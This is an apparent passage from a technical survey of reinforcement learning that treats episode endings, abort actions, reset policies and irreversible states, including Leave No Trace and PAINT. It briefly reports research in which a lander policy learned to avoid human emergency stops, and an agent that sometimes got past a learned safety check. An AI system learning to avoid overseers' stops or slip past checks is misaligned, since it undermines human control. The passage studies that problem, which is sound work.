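*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests for this problem with a pair of diagnostic tasks. In both, an agent can alternate between two states until a horizon of 10 steps or move to a terminal state and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should continue to the horizon in the first task and end the episode early in the second. Of three implementations of the same adversarial imitation algorithm, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third showed the reverse pattern. A benchmark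 with only one of the tasks would have given some of these implementations top scores because of their bias.

The problem also arises when the designer writes the reward by hand. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, trained agents to balance a two-link pendulum, with rewards shifted to be always positive or always negative. When the value after the end of an episode was set to zero, one algorithm's average score was 8,662 with positive rewards and 35.5 with negative ones. With negative rewards, the quickest way for an agent to stop losing points was to end the episode by dropping the pendulum.

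Kobayashi's fix deliberately underestimates the value after an episode ends, which raised the score under negative rewards to 8,132. It didn't help on every task. It suits episodes that end in failure, but applying it to an abort action would teach the agent not to abort.

### Learned rewards for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the discriminator learn how good it is for an episode to end. They add the absorbing state to the recorded episodes of both the expert and the agent, with a flag that marks it. If the expert's episodes typically end and the agent's don't, the discriminator gives the absorbing state a high reward, and if the expert avoids ending episodes, it gives a low one. With a learned reward $r_\Delta$ per step in the absorbing state, the final step's return becomes

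$$r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

in place of $r(s_T, a_T)$ alone. Using this formula directly made training much less stable, so they let the agent learn the value through ordinary updates. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly, with 600 human demonstrations. The always-positive reward failed completely without the absorbing-state correction, while the corrected method soon learned to imitate the demonstrators.

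The correction is weaker when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested it in five grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, the agent must open the red door out of four, but opening any door ends the episode. Opening the wrong door also ends the episode in RedBlueDoors, and touching lava ends it in DistShift. The next table gives success rates over three training runs, each tested on 20 episodes.

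| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Jena and colleagues implemented the method with a different learning algorithm from the original, which may partly explain the low scores. The scores are also low because all endings lead to the same absorbing state and share its reward, so opening the wrong door can look as good as opening the right one. An abort payoff $G(s)$ avoids this because the agent receives it on the way into the absorbing state, and the payoff can differ from state to state.

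The formula in the last row can be positive or negative, and it did best here, but Kostrikov and colleagues found a weakness in it too. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. An agent with an abort action faces a similar risk, because a reward for aborting that is right for a competent policy may be higher than any return an untrained policy can achieve.

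### What to learn from the end of an episode

Most of these algorithms bootstrap, meaning they update their estimate of one state's value using their estimate for the next state. Each update moves the first estimate towards a target, which is $r + \gamma V(s')$ on an ordinary step. At the end of an episode, the right target depends on why the episode ended.

| Why the episode or attempt stopped | Target |
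|---|---|
| The task is over | $r$ |
| The agent aborted | $G(s)$ |
| A time limit that exists only for training | $r + \gamma V(s')$ |
| A time limit that is part of the task | $r$, with the remaining time in the state |
| A recovery lasting $\tau$ steps, after which the task resumes | $r + \gamma^{1+\tau} V(s_{\text{rec}})$ |

Here $s_{\text{rec}}$ is the state after recovery. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much the treatment of time limits matters. In a small grid, one goal gave a reward of 50 and another 20, each move gave −1, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that didn't know the remaining time and treated the time limit as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that knew the remaining time stayed put in those cases, which is a form of abstention. An agent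 that treated the limit as an interruption and kept bootstrapping headed for the goal with the reward of 50, which is right if the task has no deadline. With the same bootstrapping, a Hopper agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps.

If an agent with an abort action can't observe how many steps remain, it misestimates the continuation value. In the 20-step example, an agent 9 steps from the goal should continue if it has enough time, but abort if only 8 steps remain.

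Programmers can get the time-limit target wrong even when they know the rule. In a training buffer that stores episodes one after another, the state stored after a time limit is the first state of the next episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for these calculations, warns that that state's value can't serve as the continuation value for the episode that was cut off.

A stop by a human overseer needs the same care. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, fine-tuned an existing policy for a simulated lunar lander with no reward or penalty for triggering an emergency stop, so the policy should not have changed. When they marked each stop as a true termination, the policy learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. They therefore kept the term $\gamma V(s')$ in the target and added an explicit penalty for each stop.

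### Collisions and recovery

In robot navigation, a collision usually ends the training episode and resets the scene. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects. Every collision still carries a penalty of 10 and counts as terminal in the target, but the robot stays where it is and tries again until it has used up a budget of collisions. With a budget of two, success rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unseen one, and the robot reached 50%, 70% and 80% success with at least 36.7% fewer training steps. With a budget of 50, the robot did worse throughout training than it did with immediate resets, probably because near-identical collisions filled the training data. Treating collisions as terminal in the target is consistent with the tests, where any collision counted as failure.

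If the task resumes after a collision, a terminal target is wrong. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) studied a 1/10-scale racing car that learns on the track without manual resets. A learned policy drives until the car hits a wall, a fixed controller backs it away, and the learned policy takes over again. Treating the collision as terminal discards all the value of driving after recovery. *ReBound* calls this a hidden collision penalty because it appears nowhere in the reward function. The penalty grows as recovery gets faster, because the discarded value is larger when the car can resume sooner.

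ReBound treats the collision and the recovery as one long step, with the target

$$y = r + \gamma^{1+\tau} \max_{a'} Q(s_{\text{rec}}, a')$$

where $r$ includes the explicit collision penalty and $\tau$ is the measured number of recovery steps. At a discount factor of 0.99 and the observed average of 38 steps, the recovery preserves a fraction $0.99^{38}$, or about 68%, of the value of driving on. A terminal target preserves none of it. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) treats a switch between controllers like a time-out and keeps bootstrapping. When Honda and colleagues adapted that idea to the car, they discounted the whole recovery as a single step, which makes the lost time almost free.

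The next table compares the three targets on simulated courses. Each entry gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of test runs that ended in a collision.

| Course | Terminal | Time-out | ReBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack-Sim | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| MoscowRaceway | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

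Treating collisions as less severe led to fewer of them. According to the authors, the terminal target drops almost to zero just before a collision, and the network smooths over this drop, so its estimates are worst near the walls. ReBound's target falls by only about a third there, which is easier to learn.

ReBound's gains also depend on subtracting the average reward to stabilise learning, which is legitimate here because the task never ends. Without that step, its returns were 47.4, 130.6 and 83.9, all lower than with the terminal target. On the physical car, with one training run per method, ReBound averaged 2.00 metres per second against 1.36 for the terminal target. With a different base algorithm, it improved returns on two simulated courses but lowered them from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben. The method also assumes that the car can recover from every collision.

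### Choosing the payoff

Only a limited range of payoffs is useful. In the example with a step cost of 1 and a goal worth 10, suppose the agent may start up to 30 steps from the goal and the payoff for aborting is a constant $G$. If $G$ is above 9, the agent aborts even one step from the goal. If $G$ is below −20, it never aborts. In between, it aborts when it is more than $10 - G$ steps from the goal.

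A designer can choose a value in that range by measuring how much of a person's time a call for help takes. If a step represents ten seconds of the robot's time, and a call takes two and a half minutes of a person's time, valued at the same rate, then $G$ is −15 and the robot calls only from more than 25 steps away. If the measurement leaves out the walk to the robot or the work the person had to interrupt, $G$ is too high and the robot may call about everything. Setting $G$ for every call by the worst interruption can stop the robot calling at all. Errors in the task reward have similar effects. If the designer forgets to penalise dropped trays, the tray robot's expected return from entering a blocked passage is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which is higher than the −2 for aborting, so it never turns back.

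If the agent resumes the task after the fallback, the payoff can come from the fallback's own value:

$$G(s) = -k + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\, V(s_{\text{rec}})\big]$$

where $k$ is the direct cost of the fallback and $\tau$ the time it takes. This varies with the state, as it should. *SafeExplorer* (2026) includes an analytic value for recovery in its method for simulated walking robots with an external recovery policy. The full method cut falls during training by a factor of between 21 and about 255, while matching or beating the reward of a standard algorithm.

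Overestimating the fallback's value leads to too many aborts. Even a correct estimate can lead to too many if each abort brings a new random start, because an agent that loses little by restarting will keep aborting until it gets an easy start. An underestimate can be hard to correct, since an agent that never aborts collects no evidence about how well the fallback works.

A designer who can't price help may know how much of it is available. The payoff then becomes $G(s) - \lambda$, and after each batch of episodes the training program adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$:

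$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\text{observed abort rate} - \text{target abort rate})$$

The penalty for aborting increases when the agent aborts too often and decreases when it aborts too rarely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes LEASH, which similarly controls the length of a language model's responses with a penalty that grows when they exceed a target length and shrinks when they fall below it.

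The multiplier may not converge. If every episode starts 20 steps from the goal and $G$ is 0, the agent always aborts when $\lambda$ is below 10 and never aborts when it is above 10. The agent can then meet a target of 20% only by randomising when $\lambda$ is exactly 10. A target rate can also be wrong for the conditions. The tray robot finds the passage blocked on half its errands, so with a target of 10% it would have to continue into a blocked passage on 40 of every 100 errands, and would drop the tray on about 36 of them.

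## Leave No Trace: aborting when a learned reset policy expects to fail

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Leave no Trace* that an agent can learn when to abort even if nobody has set a payoff for aborting. They trained a second policy to return the environment to its starting condition, and they stopped the agent whenever its next action seemed likely to prevent the second policy from doing so.

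Leave No Trace describes a method meant to train robots without a person standing by. In ordinary training, someone resets the scene after every episode, and the robot learns nothing while it waits. Engineers also write rules against dangerous actions, and the list grows because rules need exceptions. A ban on a robot hitting itself, for example, must still allow clapping. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that their method can be seen as a way to learn such rules automatically.

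Leave No Trace, which Eysenbach and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018, introduced early aborts triggered by a recovery policy that is still learning. Parts of the idea were older. Han, Levine and Abbeel trained forward and reset policies in 2015, but their reset policy took over only after the forward policy had failed. Richter and Roy's 2017 navigation system could abort before a dangerous move, but its recovery behaviour was hand-engineered.

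### The algorithm

The forward policy attempts the task and earns the usual task reward. The reset policy controls the same machine with the same actions, but earns a reward that is large in the states where episodes normally start. For a walking robot, that means standing upright near the origin. Training alternates between the two:

1. The forward policy proposes an action $a$ in the current state $s$.
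2. The program computes $Q_{reset}(s,a)$, the return it expects the reset policy to earn if the agent takes $a$ and the reset policy then takes over.
3. If this estimate is below a threshold $Q_{min}$, the agent doesn't execute $a$ and the reset policy takes control at once. This is the early abort. Otherwise the agent executes $a$ and the forward policy learns from the result.
4. The reset policy runs for up to a fixed number of steps and learns from them. It also takes over when the forward policy reaches its own step limit.
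5. If the last $N$ reset attempts all ended outside a set of safe states, a person restores the scene, which is a hard reset.

Both policies learn off-policy, so each can learn from actions the other chose. This also matters for the check in step 3, because $Q_{reset}$ has to assess actions that the forward policy proposes and that a good reset policy would never take.

The check restricts the agent to a set of permitted state-action pairs:

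$$\mathcal{E}^* = \{(s,a) : Q_{reset}(s,a) > Q_{min}\}$$

Eysenbach and colleagues count a state as permitted if it has at least one permitted action. But the algorithm aborts the first time it rejects a proposed action, without checking for a permitted one. If a robot proposes to step left off a ledge, the algorithm aborts the attempt even if a step to the right would have been permitted.

The hard-reset rule is also an approximation, because it is hard to show that no policy could return from a given state. An irreversible state will always produce $N$ failures in a row, but a state that a better-trained reset policy could handle can do the same. A larger $N$ saves human effort but leaves a stuck agent learning nothing for longer.

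### What the reset value measures

Suppose a reset attempt earns 1 if it reaches a starting state and 0 if it doesn't, with no discounting. If the attempt succeeds with probability $q$, its expected return is $q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0 = q$. So $Q_{reset}(s,a)$ is the probability that a reset succeeds after the agent takes $a$ in state $s$, and with a $Q_{min}$ of 0.4, the agent rejects any action that leaves less than a 40% chance of success.

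Discounting complicates this reading because it makes the threshold partly a limit on distance. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Reinforcement Learning with Example-based Resets*, used a discounted probability of return and showed that it equals $\gamma^T$ when the reset policy is certain to get back in $T$ steps and then stays there. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, the check therefore rejects any action that leaves the agent more than 229 steps from home, even if the agent is certain to return.

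In most of their robot simulations, Eysenbach and colleagues instead used graded reset rewards, such as the distance to the starting state, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, returns range from 0 to just under 100, so $Q_{reset}$ is no longer a probability. The default threshold, $Q_{min}$, was 10. A reset policy that keeps the robot forever in a state with a reward of 0.5 per step has a return of 50, which is above the threshold, even though a reset counts as successful only where the reward exceeds 0.7. Kim and colleagues object that a sensible threshold therefore depends on the environment.

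### How the permitted region grows

An early abort depends on what the reset policy can do at that point in training. For example, with $Q_{min}$ at 0.4, a robot in a corridor might have a reset policy that gets home 90% of the time from one metre away, 50% from two metres and 20% from three. The forward policy can go about two metres before the check stops it. Most attempts end with a reset from around that distance, so the reset policy practises near the limit of its ability. Getting better at two metres also helps at three, because the robot passes through the same places on the way home. Once the success rate at three metres exceeds 40%, the forward policy can go that far too. Beside a cliff, the estimates stay low because resets from the bottom never succeed.

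The same loop can stall if the estimates start below $Q_{min}$ nearly everywhere. Aborts then stop the forward policy on its first step, so the reset policy never practises from further away and nothing raises the estimates. The tray robot that stops setting out after a few early drops is stuck in the same way.

Kim and colleagues ran into this problem when they re-tested Leave No Trace on six simulated tasks, once with graded reset rewards and once with a reset reward of 0 or 1. They used a threshold of 20 for the graded rewards and 0.1 for the 0-or-1 rewards. Each cell of the next table gives the graded-reward result first and the 0-or-1 result second, both averaged over five training runs.

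| Forward task | Average return | Hard resets | Share of steps spent on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 10.38 / 5.48 | 276 / 358 | 85.7% / 89.0% |
| Throw the ball | 33.28 / 31.70 | 359 / 1,527 | 75.4% / 52.5% |
| Insert a peg | 30.50 / 1.60 | 251 / 7,175 | 71.7% / 2.6% |
| Remove a peg | 44.57 / 0.46 | 1,714 / 7,407 | 48.9% / 0.6% |
| Run near a cliff | 4.77 / 2.96 | 835 / 765 | 15.0% / 15.4% |
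| Walk near a cliff | 6.65 / 0.00 | 1,195 / 1,415 | 5.7% / 0.1% |

With 0-or-1 rewards, the agent spent under 3% of its steps on the task in three of the six cases. Aborting almost at once didn't save human effort either. On peg insertion, about a quarter of the reset attempts still failed, causing 7,175 hard resets, 29 times as many as with graded rewards. The 0-or-1 rewards bring $Q_{reset}$ closest to a probability, but they also made Leave No Trace harder to train, because the reset policy gets no reward until it happens to succeed.

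Kim and colleagues avoided needing a graded reward by training the reset policy on examples of starting states, which the robot collects at the beginning of each attempt. Their agent reached an average return of 29.20 on peg insertion and 30.27 on peg removal. It did worse than Leave No Trace with a graded reward at throwing the ball, with a return of 17.75 and 1,231 hard resets, so examples don't fully replace a well-designed reward.

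### Ensembles and three abort rules

A neural network gives a number for every state and action, including those unlike anything in its training data. An overestimate in unfamiliar territory is dangerous here, because it waves through an action that the agent can't undo. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble, a set of networks with different random starting weights that all estimate $Q_{reset}$. Where data are plentiful the networks tend to agree, and where data are scarce they tend to spread out. The paper compares three ways of turning the spread into a decision:

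- the optimistic rule aborts only if every estimate is below $Q_{min}$;
- the realist rule aborts if the mean is below $Q_{min}$;
- the pessimistic rule aborts if any estimate is below $Q_{min}$.

If five networks output 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.7 and the threshold is 0.4, the optimistic rule lets the agent continue because the highest value, 0.7, is above the threshold. The realist rule also lets it continue because the mean is 0.46. The pessimistic rule aborts because the lowest value, 0.2, is below the threshold.

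Eysenbach and colleagues expected optimism to improve exploration but cause more hard resets. In a small grid, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task when $Q_{min}$ was high. In three robot simulations, the choice of rule had little effect on the final reward or the number of resets. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from averaging out the bias of any one network in new states, and that value estimates may generalise better in continuous spaces than in a grid, where the agent must learn each cell's value separately.

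Leave No Trace also varied the size of the ensemble from 1 to 50 on a task where a robot arm pushes a puck. A single network failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets. Among ensembles of more than one network, larger ones needed slightly fewer hard resets and earned about the same reward. If this comparison used the default pessimistic rule, adding networks also made the check stricter, because the lowest of 50 estimates will usually be lower than the lowest of five.

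### Results in simulation

The first test was a grid with absorbing cells, which an agent can leave only through a hard reset. Most early aborts happened next to the start, where the forward policy kept trying to enter an absorbing cell diagonally below it. Raising $Q_{min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A second grid had two goals with the same reward, one of them absorbing. Early aborts steered the forward policy to the goal it could come back from.

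The robot simulations covered five tasks. Two of them, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg, are fully reversible. In the other three, an arm can knock a puck out of its own reach, and a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah" can fall off a cliff. Falling doesn't end the episode, so the agent stays at the bottom until it requests a hard reset.

The ball-in-cup task shows why a reset policy is useful even when no mistake is irreversible. An agent that ran only its forward policy, with no resets, failed to learn to catch a ball hanging below the cup. Once it had the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping it in the cup, so it never practised the catch again. In Leave No Trace, the reset policy repeatedly took the ball back out of the cup, and the agent learned the task, also without hard resets.

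On the other tasks, the baseline was ordinary training with a hard reset after every episode. The baseline learned somewhat faster on the puck task, but Leave No Trace reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. On the cheetah task, Leave No Trace needed about a tenth as many hard resets as the baseline and finished with a substantially higher reward, which Eysenbach and colleagues attribute to the cheetah spending less of its training at the foot of the cliff.

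Those comparisons mix two effects. A learned reset policy replaces human resets even if it never triggers an early abort, and only the rest of the saving is due to early aborts. The experiments that vary the threshold $Q_{min}$ isolate the effect of aborts better. Lowering the threshold led to more hard resets on both the puck and cheetah tasks. Raising it to 80 on the puck task gave nearly the same reward with 33% fewer hard resets. On the cheetah task, a threshold of 10 was enough to avoid 69% of what the paper calls the baseline's "early aborts". This is evidently a mistake for "hard resets", since the baseline never aborts early.

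A stricter threshold doesn't always help. Kim and colleagues, using their own version of the check, found that the cheetah needed the fewest hard resets at a threshold of 0.10. At lower thresholds it fell off the cliff, and at higher ones it aborted so often that failures of the reset policy itself probably caused the extra hard resets. The number of hard resets is roughly the number of reset attempts times the share that fail, and a stricter check increases the number of attempts while reducing the share that fail.

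Allowing the reset policy more failed attempts also greatly reduced hard resets. On the puck task, Leave No Trace used 64% fewer hard resets than the baseline with one failed attempt allowed. Allowing four attempts reduced them by a further factor of 2.5, to about 14% of the baseline's number, but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. On the cheetah task, extra attempts brought hard resets close to zero with no loss of reward.

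All the robot figures are medians over only the training runs that solved the task, out of five runs with different random seeds. In most experiments, all five runs solved it. But the medians would exclude a run in which the agent kept aborting and learned nothing, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen.

### A curriculum from the moving boundary

Early aborts happen at the edge of what the reset policy can do, so they give it starting points of increasing difficulty. Eysenbach and colleagues used this in a peg experiment by making the skill they wanted, insertion, the reset policy's task. The forward policy pulls the peg out of a hole, and the reset policy has to put it back in. Insertion earns a reward only when the peg is in the hole, which random movement almost never achieves from outside.

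Training starts with the peg in the hole. The forward policy pulls the peg out until the abort check stops it, at first after a tiny movement, and the reset policy pushes it back in. As the reset policy gets better at insertion, the aborts come later and it has to insert the peg from further out. A comparison agent was trained only on insertion, with a hard reset taking the peg out after every episode, and its reward never improved. Leave No Trace learned to insert the peg from outside the hole, and its number of hard resets levelled off after about a million steps.

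Reverse curriculum generation, an earlier technique, also begins near the goal and moves the starting point outwards, but it requires a simulator that can place the agent in any state. Here the forward policy carries the peg to each new starting point. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect when the forward policy inserted the peg. Early aborts first kept the peg close to where each attempt began, far from the hole, and later let it approach until the insertion succeeded.

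### Comparison with the optimal abort rule

The optimal rule aborts in $s$ when the abort payoff $G(s)$ exceeds the continuation value $C(s)$. Leave No Trace instead checks whether the agent could still get back after one more action. It uses neither $G(s)$ nor $C(s)$, and the value of the task doesn't affect the check.

A small case shows where the two rules part company. Let a robot choose between aborting and one ordinary action that ends the attempt, after which the reset policy takes over. Aborting now leads to a certain and free reset, so $G(s) = 0$. The ordinary action has an expected task reward of $g$, after subtracting time and energy, and leaves a probability $q$ that the reset succeeds. If it fails, a hard reset costs $K$. Then

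$$C(s) = g - (1-q)K$$

and the robot should continue when $q$ is above $1 - g/K$. The next table uses $K = 10$ and $Q_{min} = 0.4$, and gives the check the true value of $q$.

| Situation | $g$ | $q$ | $C(s)$ | Optimal rule | Leave No Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop down a ledge to deliver medicine | 20 | 0.3 | 13 | Continue | Abort |
| Drop down the same ledge to fetch a spare screw | 5 | 0.3 | −2 | Abort | Abort |
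| Push at a jammed door | −2 | 0.95 | −2.5 | Abort | Continue |

Delivering the medicine is worth more than anything a reset could lose, but Leave No Trace still blocks the delivery, which loses 13 per errand. At the jammed door, pushing has a 5% chance of earning 20 and uses up 3 in time and battery, so the robot should give up. Leave No Trace lets it push until the step limit because the robot can always go home from there.

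The correct threshold, $1 - g/K$, depends on what is at stake. With $K = 10$, it is 0.5 for the screw and −1 for the medicine, where an abort is never justified, however likely the agent is to get stuck. A constant $Q_{min}$ of 0.4 is correct only when $g$ is 6. Leave No Trace is therefore better described as a learned constraint than as a stopping decision, because it lets the agent pursue any amount of reward as long as it takes actions it can probably undo. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly describe early aborts as a learned safety constraint that changes during training.

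With a constraint, the designer doesn't need to know $K$, and the check doesn't depend on the forward policy's own value estimates, which are poor at the start of training, when the risk is greatest. The agent also loses little reward in the tasks that Eysenbach and colleagues studied. They assume that some policy can reset from at least one of the reachable states with the highest reward, so the agent can avoid irreversible states and still do well. The assumption fails for a robot that glues two parts together, because success is irreversible. With an accurate reset policy, the check would stop that robot just before the parts touched.

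The constraint is also loose. Even with exact probabilities, a $Q_{min}$ of 0.4 permits an action that leaves a 59% chance of a hard reset. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) makes recoverability an explicit constraint with a guarantee. It uses a model of the machine and the disturbances it may meet to compute the states from which the machine can reach a target region by a deadline without entering a failure region, as when a drone must dock before its battery runs out. A filter then changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep the machine within those states. Unlike Leave No Trace, this method doesn't end the attempt on the first bad proposal, but it needs a model, and the paper demonstrates it on a modified version of a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart.

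Leave No Trace has no explicit abort payoff, but training a forward policy can introduce a hidden one. Honda and colleagues point out that most reset-free methods treat the switch to the reset policy as a termination. An early abort therefore carries the same kind of hidden penalty as the racing car's collisions. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) add that treating the switch this way makes the forward policy's values depend on the behaviour of the reset policy, which is still changing, so they keep bootstrapping through the switch.

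### Limits of the method

Eysenbach and colleagues tested only in simulation, where a program can read the exact state and check whether a reset has worked. A real robot has to infer this from noisy sensors. Kim and colleagues took a version of the method to a real robot arm, which learned two tasks from scratch. One was to reach a point 40 cm away while holding a cup with a top-heavy stick in it, and the other was to put down a 30 cm peg. In the first task, dropping the stick counted as irreversible, but the task reward ignored the stick, so only the reset side of the system gave the robot an incentive to protect it. The robot trained for 80 minutes on the first task (95 including hard resets) and 160 minutes on the second (188 including hard resets), after which resets succeeded up to 90% of the time. It still needed an outside signal indicating when a reset had succeeded.

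A second limit is that the method treats all hard resets as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot that may either break a wine glass or push a block out of reach. With $g = 4$, the formula for the small case puts the right threshold at 0.2 if retrieving the block has a cost of 5, and at 0.92 if replacing the glass has a cost of 50. They suggest giving each type of hard reset its own cost and including the costs in learning, but didn't try it.

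Later researchers have also questioned whether learning to reset is worthwhile. In *When to Ask for Help*, by Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), the agent needed far fewer interventions when it requested a reset as soon as it estimated that its state was irreversible, rather than waiting until it had failed to return. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested large pre-trained robot models in simulation and found that adding a learned reset did no better than periodic outside resets alone, while forcing a reset whenever an object was out of reach worked well. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine as a program, and in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), vision-language models run the whole practice loop.

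The third limit, which is harder to engineer away, is that an agent that learns from experience can't recognise a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. The simulated cheetah, for example, has to fall off the cliff before it can learn to avoid it. An ensemble can make the agent more cautious in unfamiliar places, but it can't tell an unfamiliar cliff from an unfamiliar stretch of floor. The falls may also continue after the agent has learned where the edge is. In Kim and colleagues' cliff tasks, the forward policy earned more by moving on, kept pushing against the boundary, and sometimes got past the check. The number of hard resets was still rising at the end of training.

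## Recognising irreversible states and requesting a reset

An agent that learns from experience can't avoid every irreversible state, so it also needs to recognise when it is in one and request a hard reset. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie and colleagues introduced PAINT (proactive agent interventions), which trains a classifier to predict from the current state whether the agent is stuck. The agent therefore doesn't have to wait for a reset attempt to fail, as it does in *Leave No Trace*.

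### The reset action and the reversibility indicator

PAINT gives the agent an explicit reset action, $a_{\text{reset}}$, which calls an outside party, usually a person, to return the environment to a starting state. This is an abort action ⊥ whose fallback is a hard reset. The reversibility indicator $\mathcal{R}(s)$ is 1 if some policy could take the agent from $s$ back to the starting states and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know this value, but a person can supply it for any state as a reversibility label. Like Leave No Trace, PAINT assumes that the best policy stays in reversible states.

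The labels change what the agent learns. Once it enters an irreversible state, it remains in irreversible states until someone resets the scene. PAINT replaces every reward from then on with a constant $R_{\min} - \epsilon$, where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward the task can give and $\epsilon$ is a margin set by the designer. An endless run of the same reward has a known sum, so the target for an action that leads to $s'$ is

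$$y = \begin{cases} r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') & \text{if } \mathcal{R}(s') = 1 \\[4pt] \dfrac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \mathcal{R}(s') = 0 \end{cases}$$

With a lowest reward of 0, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, every irreversible state has a value of −10. Xie and colleagues proved that when outcomes aren't random, any action that keeps the agent in reversible states has a higher value than any action that doesn't. For random outcomes and the same discount factor, their proof requires the safer action to be more than 100 times as likely as the riskier one to keep the agent in reversible states, so it doesn't cover a riskier action that leads to an irreversible state half the time.

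The constant is also set as if the agent would stay stuck forever, although a person will soon reset the scene. It therefore leaves out the value of everything after the reset, as a terminal target does for the racing car that hits a wall, but here the penalty is deliberate.

### Labelling a trajectory by binary search

Earlier safe-learning methods needed a label for every state the agent visited. PAINT needs far fewer because the labels along a trajectory can change only once, from reversible to irreversible. If the agent can get home from state 700, it could also have got home from any earlier state by way of state 700. Labelling a trajectory of length $T$ therefore only requires finding the last reversible state, which binary search does in about $\log_2 T$ queries to a person.

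Take a trajectory of $T = 1{,}024$ states that begins with a fresh reset, so the first state is certainly reversible. The last reversible state could be any of the 1,024, and each query halves the possibilities. Suppose it is state 700:

| Query | State shown | Answer | Last reversible state lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 | Reversible | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 769 | Irreversible | 513–768 |
| 3 | 641 | Reversible | 641–768 |
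| 4 | 705 | Irreversible | 641–704 |
| 5 | 673 | Reversible | 673–704 |
| 6 | 689 | Reversible | 689–704 |
| 7 | 697 | Reversible | 697–704 |
| 8 | 701 | Irreversible | 697–700 |
| 9 | 699 | Reversible | 699–700 |
| 10 | 700 | Reversible | 700 |

Ten answers are enough to label all 1,024 states in a trajectory, and a trajectory of 200,000 states would need only 18. The number of answers needed also falls as training goes on, because an agent that gets stuck less often produces fewer, longer trajectories.

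However, one wrong answer can cause a long stretch of states to be mislabelled. Xie and colleagues ran a maze test where states inside a trap had a 20% chance of being labelled reversible. They had the search query ten neighbouring states each time and take the majority answer. The agent then succeeded 60% of the time, and less often with smaller groups.

### The classifier and its errors

The labels train a classifier $\hat{\mathcal{R}}(s)$ with outputs between 0 and 1. The agent requests a reset when the output falls below 0.5. Until the person arrives, it takes random actions, for 300 to 500 steps in most of the tasks, to collect more examples of stuck states. The person then resets the scene and labels the states visited since the previous reset. States from the current attempt have no labels yet, so the agent weights the two targets above by $\hat{\mathcal{R}}(s')$ and $1 - \hat{\mathcal{R}}(s')$.

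If the classifier's error is at most $\delta$ in every state, the policy learned with it loses at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min} + \epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy under exact labels. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a wrong label can change a state's value by a whole future of rewards, and the other because the error can recur at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% error gives a bound of 200, which is twice the highest possible return. The bound shows that the loss vanishes as the classifier becomes exact, but it can't explain why a rough classifier works. In the maze, the trained classifier marked almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including open floor. Its worst-case error was therefore large, yet the mistakes helped by keeping the agent near the route.

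Mistaking a stuck state for a reversible one is more harmful than the opposite mistake. If a kind of accident first happens late in training, the classifier may not recognise it, and the agent may go on for a long time without requesting the reset that would supply the missing labels.

### How PAINT performed

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Irreversible event | Resets | Labels |
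|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Entering a trench | Fixed, every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Tabletop | Dropping a mug outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Peg insertion | Dropping the peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Half-cheetah | Flipping onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

On the tabletop and peg tasks, PAINT used around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than the earlier methods Leave No Trace and reversibility-aware exploration. Reversibility-aware exploration needs no labels and instead learns to predict which of two states normally comes first. A third method, MEDAL, had no rule for requesting help, used only 10 scheduled resets and made no real progress. On the cheetah task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a comparison agent that had labels for all 3 million steps and called for help as soon as the cheetah flipped over.

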